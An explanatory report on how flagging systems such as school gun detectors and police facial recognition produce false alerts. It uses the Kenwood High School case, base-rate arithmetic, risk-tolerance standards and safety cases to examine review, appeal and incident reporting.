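# Review, appeal and incident reporting for AI systems with known error rates

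## How can a system that works as designed still harm the wrong person?

Many public bodies and companies use software to single out people or cases for possible action. For example, a camera program detects a possible gun outside a school, a face-matching tool suggests a suspect to the police, or a scoring model marks a benefit claim as possible fraud. Each of these outputs is a *flag*. Some flags are wrong, and the organisations that build or sell such systems (*providers*) and those that use them (*deployers*) generally know that some will be. Review, appeal and incident reporting can limit the damage. In a review, someone checks a flag, ideally before anyone acts on it. In an appeal, the affected person asks for a decision to be reconsidered and changed. Incident reporting passes on what went wrong so that it happens less often.

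A review can catch an error and still not prevent harm. After a false gun alert at an American school in October 2025, trained staff caught the mistake within two minutes, but police still handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been holding a packet of crisps.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

The cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, feed images to Omnilert, a program from a company of the same name that searches them for objects that look like firearms. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district introduced the program in 2023 and has had it in every school since the spring of 2024, on more than 7,000 cameras. When the program raises an alert, trained staff in the district's safety department either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nothing further should happen. Principals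 and some other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations only for their awareness.

According to the district's timeline, Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. on 20 October. By 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a county police official who works with schools had looked at the alert and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer based at the school. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

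The student, Taki Allen, told WMAR-2 News that about eight police cars came and that officers got out with their guns pointed at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. He had been waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. All four sued in November 2026. They allege that police handcuffed and searched all of them, according to *Omnilert*, a page on the website of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the civil rights organisation that represents them. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

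Three people cancelled the alert eleven minutes before the principal called and seventeen minutes before the first officer arrived, so speed was not the problem. The police also had the information, because one of the three worked for them.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the cancellation went unnoticed, and The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, reported the findings in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone can make it easy to overlook the text announcing a cancellation. The principal reported noticing it only after trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had cleared the school grounds. Investigators heard that administrators had attended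 in-person training before the system went live, but nobody could produce attendance logs. The Inspector General also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, WMAR-2 News reported.

He recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that school executives and police train on the procedures twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations.

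In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer said that the principal overrode the cancellation, while the district has always maintained that the principal did not know of it. The difference matters a great deal for blame but less for design, because on either account one person outside the reviewing group could revive a cancelled alert by contacting one police officer.

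### What "worked as intended" covers

Within days, both Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked as intended, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County councilman calls for review of school gun-detection system*. Omnilert also called the alert a false positive. GovTech reported that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" because it alerted administrators and safety officers, who then checked the alert.

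The claim that the system worked as designed is partly right, though it sounds evasive. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it builds the system to send "anything that could be a firearm" to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. A detector built this way will sometimes flag a crisp packet, and its designers expect people to catch the false alarms, as the district's reviewers did.

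The claim is harder to defend for Omnilert's monitoring team, who saw the image before the district did and let it through. A company spokesperson said the object closely resembled a gun, but Allen thought it looked like a bag of crisps when an officer showed him the picture. The claim fails altogether for the wider arrangement of phones, people and police procedures that relayed the alert and brought armed officers to four teenagers.

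Whether the system worked depends on how much of this counts as "the system". Omnilert has publicised a radio interview in which the Inspector General said that it "works 100% of the time". According to the same account, human reviewers dismissed about 96% of alerts. Both statements can be true only if "works" means that the software reliably sends an alert when it detects something gun-like. That is a fair description of a detector, but it doesn't cover what happens to a person the detector flags.

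### Why some errors are normal

A *false positive* flags a person or case that did not warrant it, and a *false negative* misses one that did. School weapon detectors produce both. Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025) reports that earlier that year, Omnilert's technology failed to detect the gun of a student who killed one schoolmate and injured another before shooting himself. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, brought a complaint against Evolv, which sells walk-through scanners, over its claims to detect all weapons. CBS News' *AI security company made false claims about weapons-detection system* describes one case from the complaint, in which a knife got past an Evolv scanner at a New York school and a child was stabbed. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing.

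A detector typically gives each image a score and raises a flag when the score passes a set level, the *threshold*. Lowering the threshold makes the software miss fewer guns but flag more harmless objects, such as crisp packets, and raising it does the reverse. Better software and cameras can reduce both kinds of error, but no threshold eliminates both unless every gun scores higher than every harmless object. The Inspector General attributed the Kenwood alert to the position and angle of a hand near the hip, holding something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Some guns and many harmless objects look like that on a security camera.

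Some providers still promise no false positives, but human reviewers also make mistakes, and such a promise needs evidence of how often they do. In WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026), the chief executive of VOLT AI, an Omnilert competitor about to start a pilot elsewhere in Maryland, in Montgomery County, said that human checks ensure that no false positives go out to the school or the emergency line. He said his system would never make the Kenwood error because it has a human component. Omnilert also had a human component, a monitoring team that looked at the Kenwood image and passed it on.

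How much harm an error rate causes depends on what people do after each alert. In the city of Baltimore, whose school district is separate from the county's, 27 high schools use Evolv scanners. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* gives the district's figures. Of 14,000 entries each morning, roughly 30% set off an alert, or about 4,200 a day, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next, up to the time of the report. A school can live with thousands of false alerts if staff only have to glance into a bag, though this takes time and patience, but nobody would tolerate even a hundredth as many if each one brought armed police.

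A detection system can be accurate without its alerts being safe to act on. The Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to the students' complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. The rating measures how strongly the software matched the image to what it is designed to detect. It can be read as a nine-in-ten chance that the boy had a gun only if someone has compared past ratings with what was actually there. The Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, which is evidence against that reading. Because guns are rare at schools and the cameras run constantly, even a good detector can produce mostly unneeded alerts.

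The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* interprets that last figure to mean that 99% of alerts were false positives. But according to Omnilert, the alerts that reviewers dismissed included some for police officers and school resource officers. A program that flags an officer's pistol has correctly detected a gun, even though there is no reason to send a patrol car. Whether this counts as a false positive depends on whether a flag is meant to indicate a gun or a threat, and a deployer has to decide that before it can interpret its error rate.

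### From flag to report

The events at Kenwood follow the same sequence as whenever software singles people out: flag, review, action, appeal and report. Each step offers a temporary chance to limit harm.

| Step | What a safeguard can still do | What is already out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Set a sensible threshold; place and light the cameras well | A gun that no camera can see |
| Review | Cancel a false positive before anyone acts | A false negative, since there is no flag to look at |
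| Action | Check that the flag still stands; hold back or choose a milder step | Harm from steps already taken |
| Appeal | Reverse a decision still in force; award compensation | The search, the arrest or the missed treatment itself |
| Report | Change the system for the next person | What happened to this one |

A *pre-harm review* is a check that someone finishes before any harmful action begins. Kenwood had one, and it produced the right result with 17 minutes to spare. It failed to protect anyone because the precinct could send officers in response to a telephone call without asking whether the alert behind the call was still active.

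The students allege that the police had the picture but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. If so, the officers also missed a chance to prevent the harm, because a few seconds spent looking at the image might have led to a conversation instead of an armed stop and handcuffs.

An appeal could not have helped Allen, because he did not know that a camera had flagged him and the events were over before he could have asked anyone to reconsider. Someone who loses a benefit can appeal while the decision stands and perhaps get the money back, but a search at gunpoint cannot be reversed. The remaining remedy is a lawsuit, which the students filed nearly 13 months later. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

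Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, near misses and incidents. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm. At Kenwood, the hazard was that a cancelled alert still looked live on the phone of someone who could call the police, and it existed every evening before 20 October. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a principal starting to dial and then noticing the cancellation. An *incident* is an event in which harm occurred. Allen is now in therapy, according to his grandfather, so Kenwood was an incident. It was also a near miss for something far worse. The students say one officer thanked them for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem".

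Near misses are worth collecting because they expose a hazard before anyone is harmed, but the public record on Kenwood begins with the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, logged the case as *Incident 1250*, based on three press articles. Its editors also point to another reported false alert from the same system, which led to students being relocated at Parkville High School in November 2025. Maryland has an official process for serious events in schools, in which the district notifies a state agency, meets with the police and files a report on the lessons. For the school year of the Kenwood alert, the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Maryland Public School Critical Life-Threatening Incident After-Action Summary Report* (2026) covers one event, in Montgomery County, and does not mention Kenwood.

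### One decision or the whole system

The three officials who cancelled the alert had to judge whether one image showed a gun, and they judged correctly. It was not their job in those two minutes to ask whether fifteen people needed to receive the alert, or whether a cancellation would reach someone who had already opened the picture. Those questions concern the whole system, and answering them takes records from many alerts: how many the software raised, how many the reviewers cancelled, how many reached the police anyway, and how many guns nobody flagged.

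GovTech reported that at a press conference that week, Rogers rejected the idea of a comprehensive evaluation and suggested that the district already reviewed the system regularly. But a district can carefully review every alert and never discover that its cancellations go unread, because each file will show a correct decision.

One alert also cannot show whether the system is biased. That requires comparing false positive rates between groups over many alerts. Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias because, according to The Banner, the software does not consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. That explanation covers only the software's inputs. A program that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with one group than with another, for instance if cameras render dark skin poorly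 in low light.

The Inspector General's inquiry went beyond the single decision to examine training, the list of recipients and the format of the messages. His recommendations make it less likely that a principal will miss a cancellation, but they do not stop a mistaken call from leading to a police response. The Lawyers' Committee is arguing a case, but it has identified the right gap. It proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The remedies in the district's list of next steps, published eight days after the event, are reminders, training and counselling.

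The district was still standing by the system in November 2026, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) is conducting a broader two-year study. It spent the first year documenting which weapon detection systems the state's public middle and high schools use, and its evaluation and recommendations are due in December 2026. The published reports will omit information about individual schools, which state law protects, so parents at Kenwood will not learn from them how often the cameras there are wrong.

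## How many false alarms does an error rate produce, and how many are too many?

Even if Baltimore County published an error rate for its cameras, parents could not tell from it alone how far to trust an alert. They would also need to know how rare guns are in the images the software checks. When a system looks for something very rare, almost all of its alerts can be false even if it classifies almost every image correctly.

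### From an error rate to a number of false flags

The *base rate* is the share of checked cases that contain what the system is meant to detect. The *sensitivity* is the share of those cases that the system flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of all other cases that it wrongly flags. Together, these three rates determine the *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that are correct.

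Suppose a system makes a million checks a day, and 10 of them are true cases. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags nine and misses one. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990 checks. Staff therefore receive about 1,009 flags a day, of which nine are correct, so the positive predictive value is 0.9%.

The same steps work for any system. With a base rate *b*, a sensitivity *s* and a false-positive rate *f*, the correct flags make up *s* × *b* of all checks and the false flags make up *f* × (1 − *b*). So:

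positive predictive value = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Correct flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

A provider could truthfully advertise the system in the top row as 99.9% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, because it would miss only the 10 true cases in a million checks. Even if the system caught all 10 cases, the share of correct flags would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly the base rate, which here is one in 100,000.

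The positive predictive value also changes when a deployer uses the same software for a different purpose. If investigators had already narrowed the list so that one case in ten was true, 99% of the flags from the system in the top row would be correct. A value measured in one deployment is therefore a poor estimate for another, unless true cases are about equally common in both.

### Choosing a threshold

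Raising the threshold removes false flags but also some correct ones. Suppose that in the million-check example, a higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% and the sensitivity from 90% to 60%. Staff now receive 16 flags a day, six of them correct. The system falsely flags 990 fewer people each day but misses four true cases instead of one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a false flag affects the person flagged and how a missed case affects others.

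A simple rule connects these costs to a decision. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, C_FP the cost of acting wrongly, and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because it does harm only if the flag is false. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is smaller than *p* × C_FN, or in other words when:

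*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a pointless second look at an image does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 1,000, a second look is worthwhile whenever the chance of a true case is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Flags that are right 0.9% of the time are well above that threshold. If a wrongful arrest is as bad as a missed case, an arrest requires a probability above 50%. If it is ten times as bad, as in the old maxim that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers, the figure is 91%. The same flag can therefore justify a second look but fall far short of justifying an arrest. A deployer can reasonably set the software to a low threshold as long as an arrest requires much stronger evidence than a second look does.

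The rule requires a real probability, and the score a system displays may not be one, as with the 90% confidence rating at Kenwood. The rule also applies to each flag separately, so some flags may not be worth acting on even when the average flag is. In the example above, lowering the threshold again would add 993 flags a day, of which only three (0.3%) would be correct. If a second look were worthwhile only above 0.5%, these extra flags would not justify one, even though the average flag would.

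### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, has published figures for a facial recognition system it uses weekly. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how it works. Cameras film people in a public place, and software converts each face into numbers and compares them with the faces on a watchlist. If a comparison reaches a pre-set score, the system raises an alert, the force's word for a flag. Officers then compare the two images and decide what to do. According to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, the watchlist has about 17,000 people on it, and most of the pictures come from police custody.

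The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and raised 10 false alerts, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force puts the false alert rate at 0.0003% of faces scanned. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten. The deployments led to 962 arrests of other people.

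Dividing false alerts by total alerts instead of faces gives a much larger percentage. The local news site South East Londoner reports from deployment records that this rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Ten false alerts at about that rate would mean roughly 2,000 total alerts, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same period.

Both percentages are low for London, but a trial at the city's railway stations shows that they can differ widely. Between February and July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

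| | Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | British Transport Police, February to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | More than 3 million | More than 500,000 |
| Alerts | Roughly 2,000 (estimate) | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 0.0003% | 0.0002% |
| False alerts per alert | About 0.5% | 100% |

The false alarm rate per face is the chance that the system wrongly flags a passer-by on one walk past the camera. The rate per alert is the chance that the person an officer sees on the screen is the wrong one. The railway trial had a slightly lower rate per face than the Metropolitan Police, but its rate per alert was 100%. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, every alert is false, however good the software is. One alert is also too few to judge the software by. Police in Western Australia, using the same algorithm, got 209 alerts from more than 900,000 faces.

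The Metropolitan Police's alerts are mostly correct for two reasons. The false-positive rate is about 300 times lower than the 0.1% in the million-check example. True cases were also far more common than one in 100,000, since about one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert. The result is strong and much better than in 2020, when most alerts were wrong.

A correct alert does not always identify someone the police want to arrest. During a deployment that a Straits Times reporter watched, officers briefly questioned one man and let him go, because the alert related to court restrictions on him. These figures also do not measure sensitivity, because nobody can count the people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert.

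Alerts that nobody follows up also make the share of false alerts uncertain. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists confirmed and unconfirmed alerts separately. On 12 December 2025 in Manchester city centre, the system scanned 40,766 faces and raised 15 alerts. The register lists 13 as true and confirmed, two as true but unconfirmed, and none as false. If the two unconfirmed alerts were wrong, 13% of that day's alerts were false instead of none.

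More recent London figures are less detailed. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts "last year" from more than three million faces, while Biometric Update cites a police figure of 4.2 million faces for last year. With either total, the rate is still three or four false alerts per million faces. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reported that the force had not yet published a 2026 annual report.

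### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether the disparity was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, and the software made mistakes equally often with everyone, at least eight of ten false alerts would fall on Black people about one time in 18, which could well be chance. If 30% were, that would happen about one time in 600, and chance would be a poor explanation. The force would have to estimate the share, because it immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone who does not match. The make-up of London as a whole is not a safe substitute, because the force sends the cameras to areas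 with more crime.

In the 30% case, the published rate of three false alerts per million faces would also hide a gap between groups. Black people would have had about nine per million and everyone else about one. Ten errors are too few to establish or rule out such a gap.

Controlled tests can use far more data to compare groups. The Metropolitan Police says that independent testing has found consistent performance across groups. Results vary with the software, however. According to Biometric Update, assessments by Britain's National Physical Laboratory found strong results for algorithms from NEC and Idemia, but also found that relying on years-old algorithms from a third supplier, Cognitec, can produce disproportionate differences between groups. The government plans to require police to show independent evidence that their systems do not discriminate by age, gender or race. How much testing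 that evidence requires is a question to settle before a system goes live.

Software with the same error rate for every community can still harm some communities more than others. If the police scan one community twice as often as another, its members will get twice as many false alerts. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argues in a report that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026).

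In February 2024, before the period the annual report covers, the system flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge station because it had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey write that officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents.

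Thompson's own risk was always higher than three in a million, because he may set off an alert whenever he passes a camera as long as a close relative who looks like him is on the watchlist. His case is also a reason not to assume that every false alert ends within five minutes. Face matches elsewhere have led to wrongful arrests.

### What engineers mean by a tolerable risk

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's facial recognition policy and lost in April 2026. The judges considered whether the policy left officers too much discretion but expressly declined to weigh the merits of the technology, so the ruling does not settle how many errors are acceptable.

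Safety engineers approach that kind of question by starting with risk. IEC 61511, a standard for process plants such as refineries, defines risk as the frequency of harm combined with its severity (IEC, 2003). By that measure, one armed stop at Kenwood can outweigh thousands of bag checks in the city of Baltimore.

The next step is to decide how much risk to allow. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. It regards broadly acceptable risks as insignificant. Between these two regions are risks that people will tolerate for the sake of a benefit, provided someone keeps reducing them.

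The HSE gives rough boundaries for the annual risk of death. A risk above one in 1,000 is unacceptable for nearly all workers. The limit is one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. The HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits rarely decide a case, since most British industries do much better.

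In the middle region, risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an organisation must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can cost somewhat more than it saves and still be compulsory. The organisation must also justify leaving a measure out.

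IEC 61508, a general standard for automatic protection systems, sets numerical targets for how reliably a safety function must work. The targets fall into four bands, called safety integrity levels, and the measure of reliability depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (for functions needed once a year or less) | Dangerous failures (for functions needed more often, or continuously) |
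|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A shutdown valve that closes perhaps once in ten years belongs in the middle column, and car brakes, which drivers use all the time, belong in the right-hand column.

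### Do these standards fit a lost hour or a lost income?

The IEC 61508 bands are a poor fit for systems like London's face recognition. Its rate of three false alerts per million faces looks better than level 4 in the middle column. But the system checks faces continuously, so the right-hand column applies, and ten errors in a year is about one every 900 hours, more than a hundred times too many for level 1. Quoting only the first comparison would be a misuse of the standard.

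Neither comparison is really valid, because the bands count failures to act when action is needed, so they suit false negatives better. A detector with 90% sensitivity misses one case in ten, which falls just short of level 1. IEC 61511 classes a false trip, in which a protection system shuts down a plant for no reason, as a "safe failure". That label makes sense in a refinery, where a needless shutdown normally leaves the plant in a safe state, and engineers try to limit false trips largely because they cost money. But a false alarm that leads to an armed stop or ends someone's benefit payments directly causes harm.

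The definition of harm is too narrow as well. IEC 61511 limits it to physical injury and damage to health, and the HSE's numerical boundaries cover only deaths. A night in a cell or a missed rent payment might not count. The arithmetic would allow a wider definition, but someone would have to decide how severe such harms are. The HSE already does something similar for injuries, by comparing how society rates a major injury with how it rates a risk of death. Lost income adds a complication because its severity grows with time. A benefit payment that arrives a day late may be an annoyance, but a family can lose its home if payments stop for three months.

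ALARP transfers much better because it doesn't require an agreed monetary value for a wrongful arrest. At Kenwood, the status check that the Lawyers' Committee wants dispatchers to make would have taken seconds. It is hard to see how a district or a police force could call that effort grossly disproportionate to the risk of officers pointing guns at a child.

The people who bear the errors are often not the people who benefit. Suppose a fraud filter saves a benefits agency £1 million a year and wrongly stops payments to 100 people, who lose £2,000 each. Subtracting the losses from the savings leaves a net gain of £800,000, but the agency keeps the savings and the 100 claimants cannot pay for food or rent. The cost rule for thresholds has the same weakness as this calculation, because it adds up costs regardless of who bears them.

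The HSE's framework has a partial answer. Its upper limit protects each individual, so large benefits to others cannot normally justify an exception, and it is stricter for people who did not choose the risk. The HSE also accepts that a risk can be low on average and still fall unfairly on vulnerable groups. In its example, the average annual risk of death from gas in Britain in the late 1990s was about one in 1.5 million, within the broadly acceptable region. The HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were saving money on safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at risk.

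A similar limit for facial recognition would have to count errors per person per year, because a rate per face doesn't reflect how often someone passes a camera. The Metropolitan Police plans fixed cameras across London's West End and Soho. A shop worker who passes one twice each working day would make about 450 passes a year. At the 2024–25 rate, and if errors fell at random, the worker's chance of at least one false alert would be about one in 670 a year. Many people would accept that chance of a five-minute conversation, but the same chance of an arrest would be alarming. The chance could be far higher for someone in Thompson's position, so a limit that protects individuals has to apply to the people most at risk rather than the average passer-by.

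Choosing the limit is a political decision. The HSE says its own boundaries came from long deliberation and negotiation, and reflect what the people concerned value and what is practicable. A police force that sets its own limit is weighing its arrests against other people's time and liberty. The British government plans an independent body with the power to pause police facial recognition, which could set and enforce a limit of this kind.

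## What should be shown before the system is switched on?

A limit on errors protects people only if someone checks that the system can stay within it, ideally before the system goes live. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft do this by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea to the regulations Britain introduced after the accident at the Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s.

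### What goes into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim that evidence could disprove. For example, a year of records could show that "Guards will wrongly search fewer than ten visitors a year" is false, but "The scanner is safe" is too vague to disprove.

The argument splits this claim into smaller ones and explains why it holds if they all do. Each of the smallest claims rests on evidence, such as test results, training records or maintenance logs. Engineers often draw the claims and evidence as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation, which makes unsupported claims easy to spot. The argument also has to cover how the system's parts interact, because they can cause harm in combination even if each part passes its own test.

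A safety case also has to state the context of use: where the system runs, which software version it uses, who receives its flags and what they do next. What they do next matters most, because a system that prompts a bag check needs a much weaker safety case than one that prompts an armed stop.

Finally, the case has to convince someone. In Britain's nuclear industry, a plant's operator writes the safety case and government inspectors assess it, using guidance such as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). The public record on Kenwood mentions no outside body that had to be convinced before the district switched on Omnilert's software.

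### Looking for hazards

A safety argument covers only the hazards that someone has thought of, so engineers look for hazards first and derive the safety goals from what they find, as *ACCESS* (2024) describes. Three methods are common, and each would have had a fair chance of exposing the hazard at Kenwood.

Failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from a system's parts. For each part, the analysts list the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure, how serious they would be and how the failure would be detected. For example, a cancellation message can fail to send, arrive late, or arrive and go unread. An unread message is the hardest of these to detect, because the log shows a correct cancellation. The method's weakness is that it usually considers only one failure at a time.

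In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team examines each part of the design using guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "as well as". Chemical engineers developed the method for the flow of liquids through pipes, but it also works for the flow of messages. For the step "the software sends the alert to the reviewers", the words "as well as" lead the team to ask who else gets the alert. At Kenwood, the other recipients included a principal who could call the police. The method depends on including people who know how the work is really done, since only they can say what a principal does with a text message at seven in the evening.

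To build a fault tree, analysts write the harm at the top and work down to the events that, alone or together, would cause it. For example, armed police respond to a harmless object if the software raises a false flag *and* either reviewers wrongly confirm it *or* somebody acts on it after the reviewers have cancelled it.

Adding numbers to the tree shows which branch leads to the most armed responses. Suppose a district gets 1,000 false flags a year, reviewers wrongly confirm one in 1,000, and one in 500 of the cancelled flags still leads to a call to the police. That makes about three armed responses a year, one from wrong confirmations and two from cancelled flags. If dispatchers check the status of every alert and this stops nine in ten of the calls about cancelled flags, the total falls to about 1.2. Most of the remaining responses come from wrong confirmations, which a status check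 cannot catch, so reducing the total much further requires a different measure, perhaps having officers study the picture on the way.

### A fragment of a case for a gun detector

A district's top claim could be that armed police never confront a student because of a flag that trained staff have not confirmed, or have cancelled. This is better than claiming that armed police never confront a student because of an unreviewed flag. The events at Kenwood would not have contradicted that weaker claim, because three people had reviewed the flag.

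The context might be every camera in the district's schools, at all hours, with the current software and police procedures. Four smaller claims could support the top one.

| Smaller claim | Evidence that would support it | What happened at Kenwood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the review team sees a flag before the team confirms it | The software's recipient list and message settings | Fifteen people received the alert, including the principal |
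| Trained staff review every flag, including in the evening | Staff rotas and records of response times | Staff cancelled the alert within two minutes |
| Anyone who does see a flag learns of its cancellation | Drills that record who noticed | The principal missed the cancellation |
| Dispatchers send officers to a camera alert only while it stands | Dispatch rules, and call records compared with the alert log | The precinct sent officers on the strength of a telephone call |

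Three of the four claims would have failed at Kenwood, and the district could have found two of the failures by reading a settings page and asking the police one question. Finding the third might have taken only a few drills.

The fragment leaves out two claims that a full case would need. The first is about how often reviewers confirm a harmless object as a gun, because the top claim doesn't cover flags that staff confirm by mistake. The second is another top claim, that police hear of a real gun without dangerous delay. Each safeguard in the table takes time, so a case that covered only false positives could justify a system too slow to help in a shooting.

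### How far testing can go

People tend to overestimate how much they can learn about a system's failure rate from a run of successes, though a test that the system passes is the most natural evidence to show.

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For a higher *p*, such a clean run would be so unlikely that the tester can reasonably rule it out. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives:

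*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Running 3,000 trials without a failure supports only the claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If one of the 3,000 fails, the supported limit rises to about one in 630. A tester would need to check a million faces without a false alert to support a rate as low as London's three false alerts per million faces.

Running a drill takes far more resources than testing the software on a face. If a district runs 60 drills and nobody acts on a cancelled alert, people could still be acting on one in 20. That would not be reassuring, because a busy system might cancel hundreds of alerts a year. The district would do better to change the design, for instance by having the software withdraw the picture from every phone when staff cancel an alert, and then test whether the withdrawal works.

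The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the tester recognises every failure. Three thousand images taken in one corridor on one afternoon count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied this reasoning to extreme reliability targets. For some aircraft functions, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that a statistician who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for some period without failing, can give it only an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. Other evidence helps, including a careful development process, experience with similar programs and mathematical proof. They examined each kind and concluded that even all of it together could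 not justify such extreme figures for complex software. They therefore recommended designing the whole system so that it does not rely on a program for more than anyone can demonstrate.

Few systems that flag people need a failure rate of one in a billion, but the argument still applies whenever the target failure rate is much lower than the testing can support. Updates make this more likely because, strictly, a record without failures is evidence only about the version that produced it. After an update, the developer either tests again from zero or explains why the change could not have made the system worse. This is often hard to explain for machine-learning software, because retraining can change its response to any image.

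A change of setting can also invalidate old results, even if the software stays the same. Examples include new cameras, winter coats or a different dispatch procedure. Dropping a step between a trial and full use can do so too, as when Britain's tax authority dropped a check on child benefit claims. Keeping track of these changes is laborious. *ACCESS* cites research finding that engineers mostly trace the effect of changes on their safety cases by hand, sometimes without any record linking the evidence to the claims.

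### Safety cases for AI in use

Driverless cars have some of the most developed safety cases of any AI system, partly because test driving alone can't show that they are safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than human drivers in the United States. This applies the 3/*n* rule to a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and no company would leave its software unchanged for that long.

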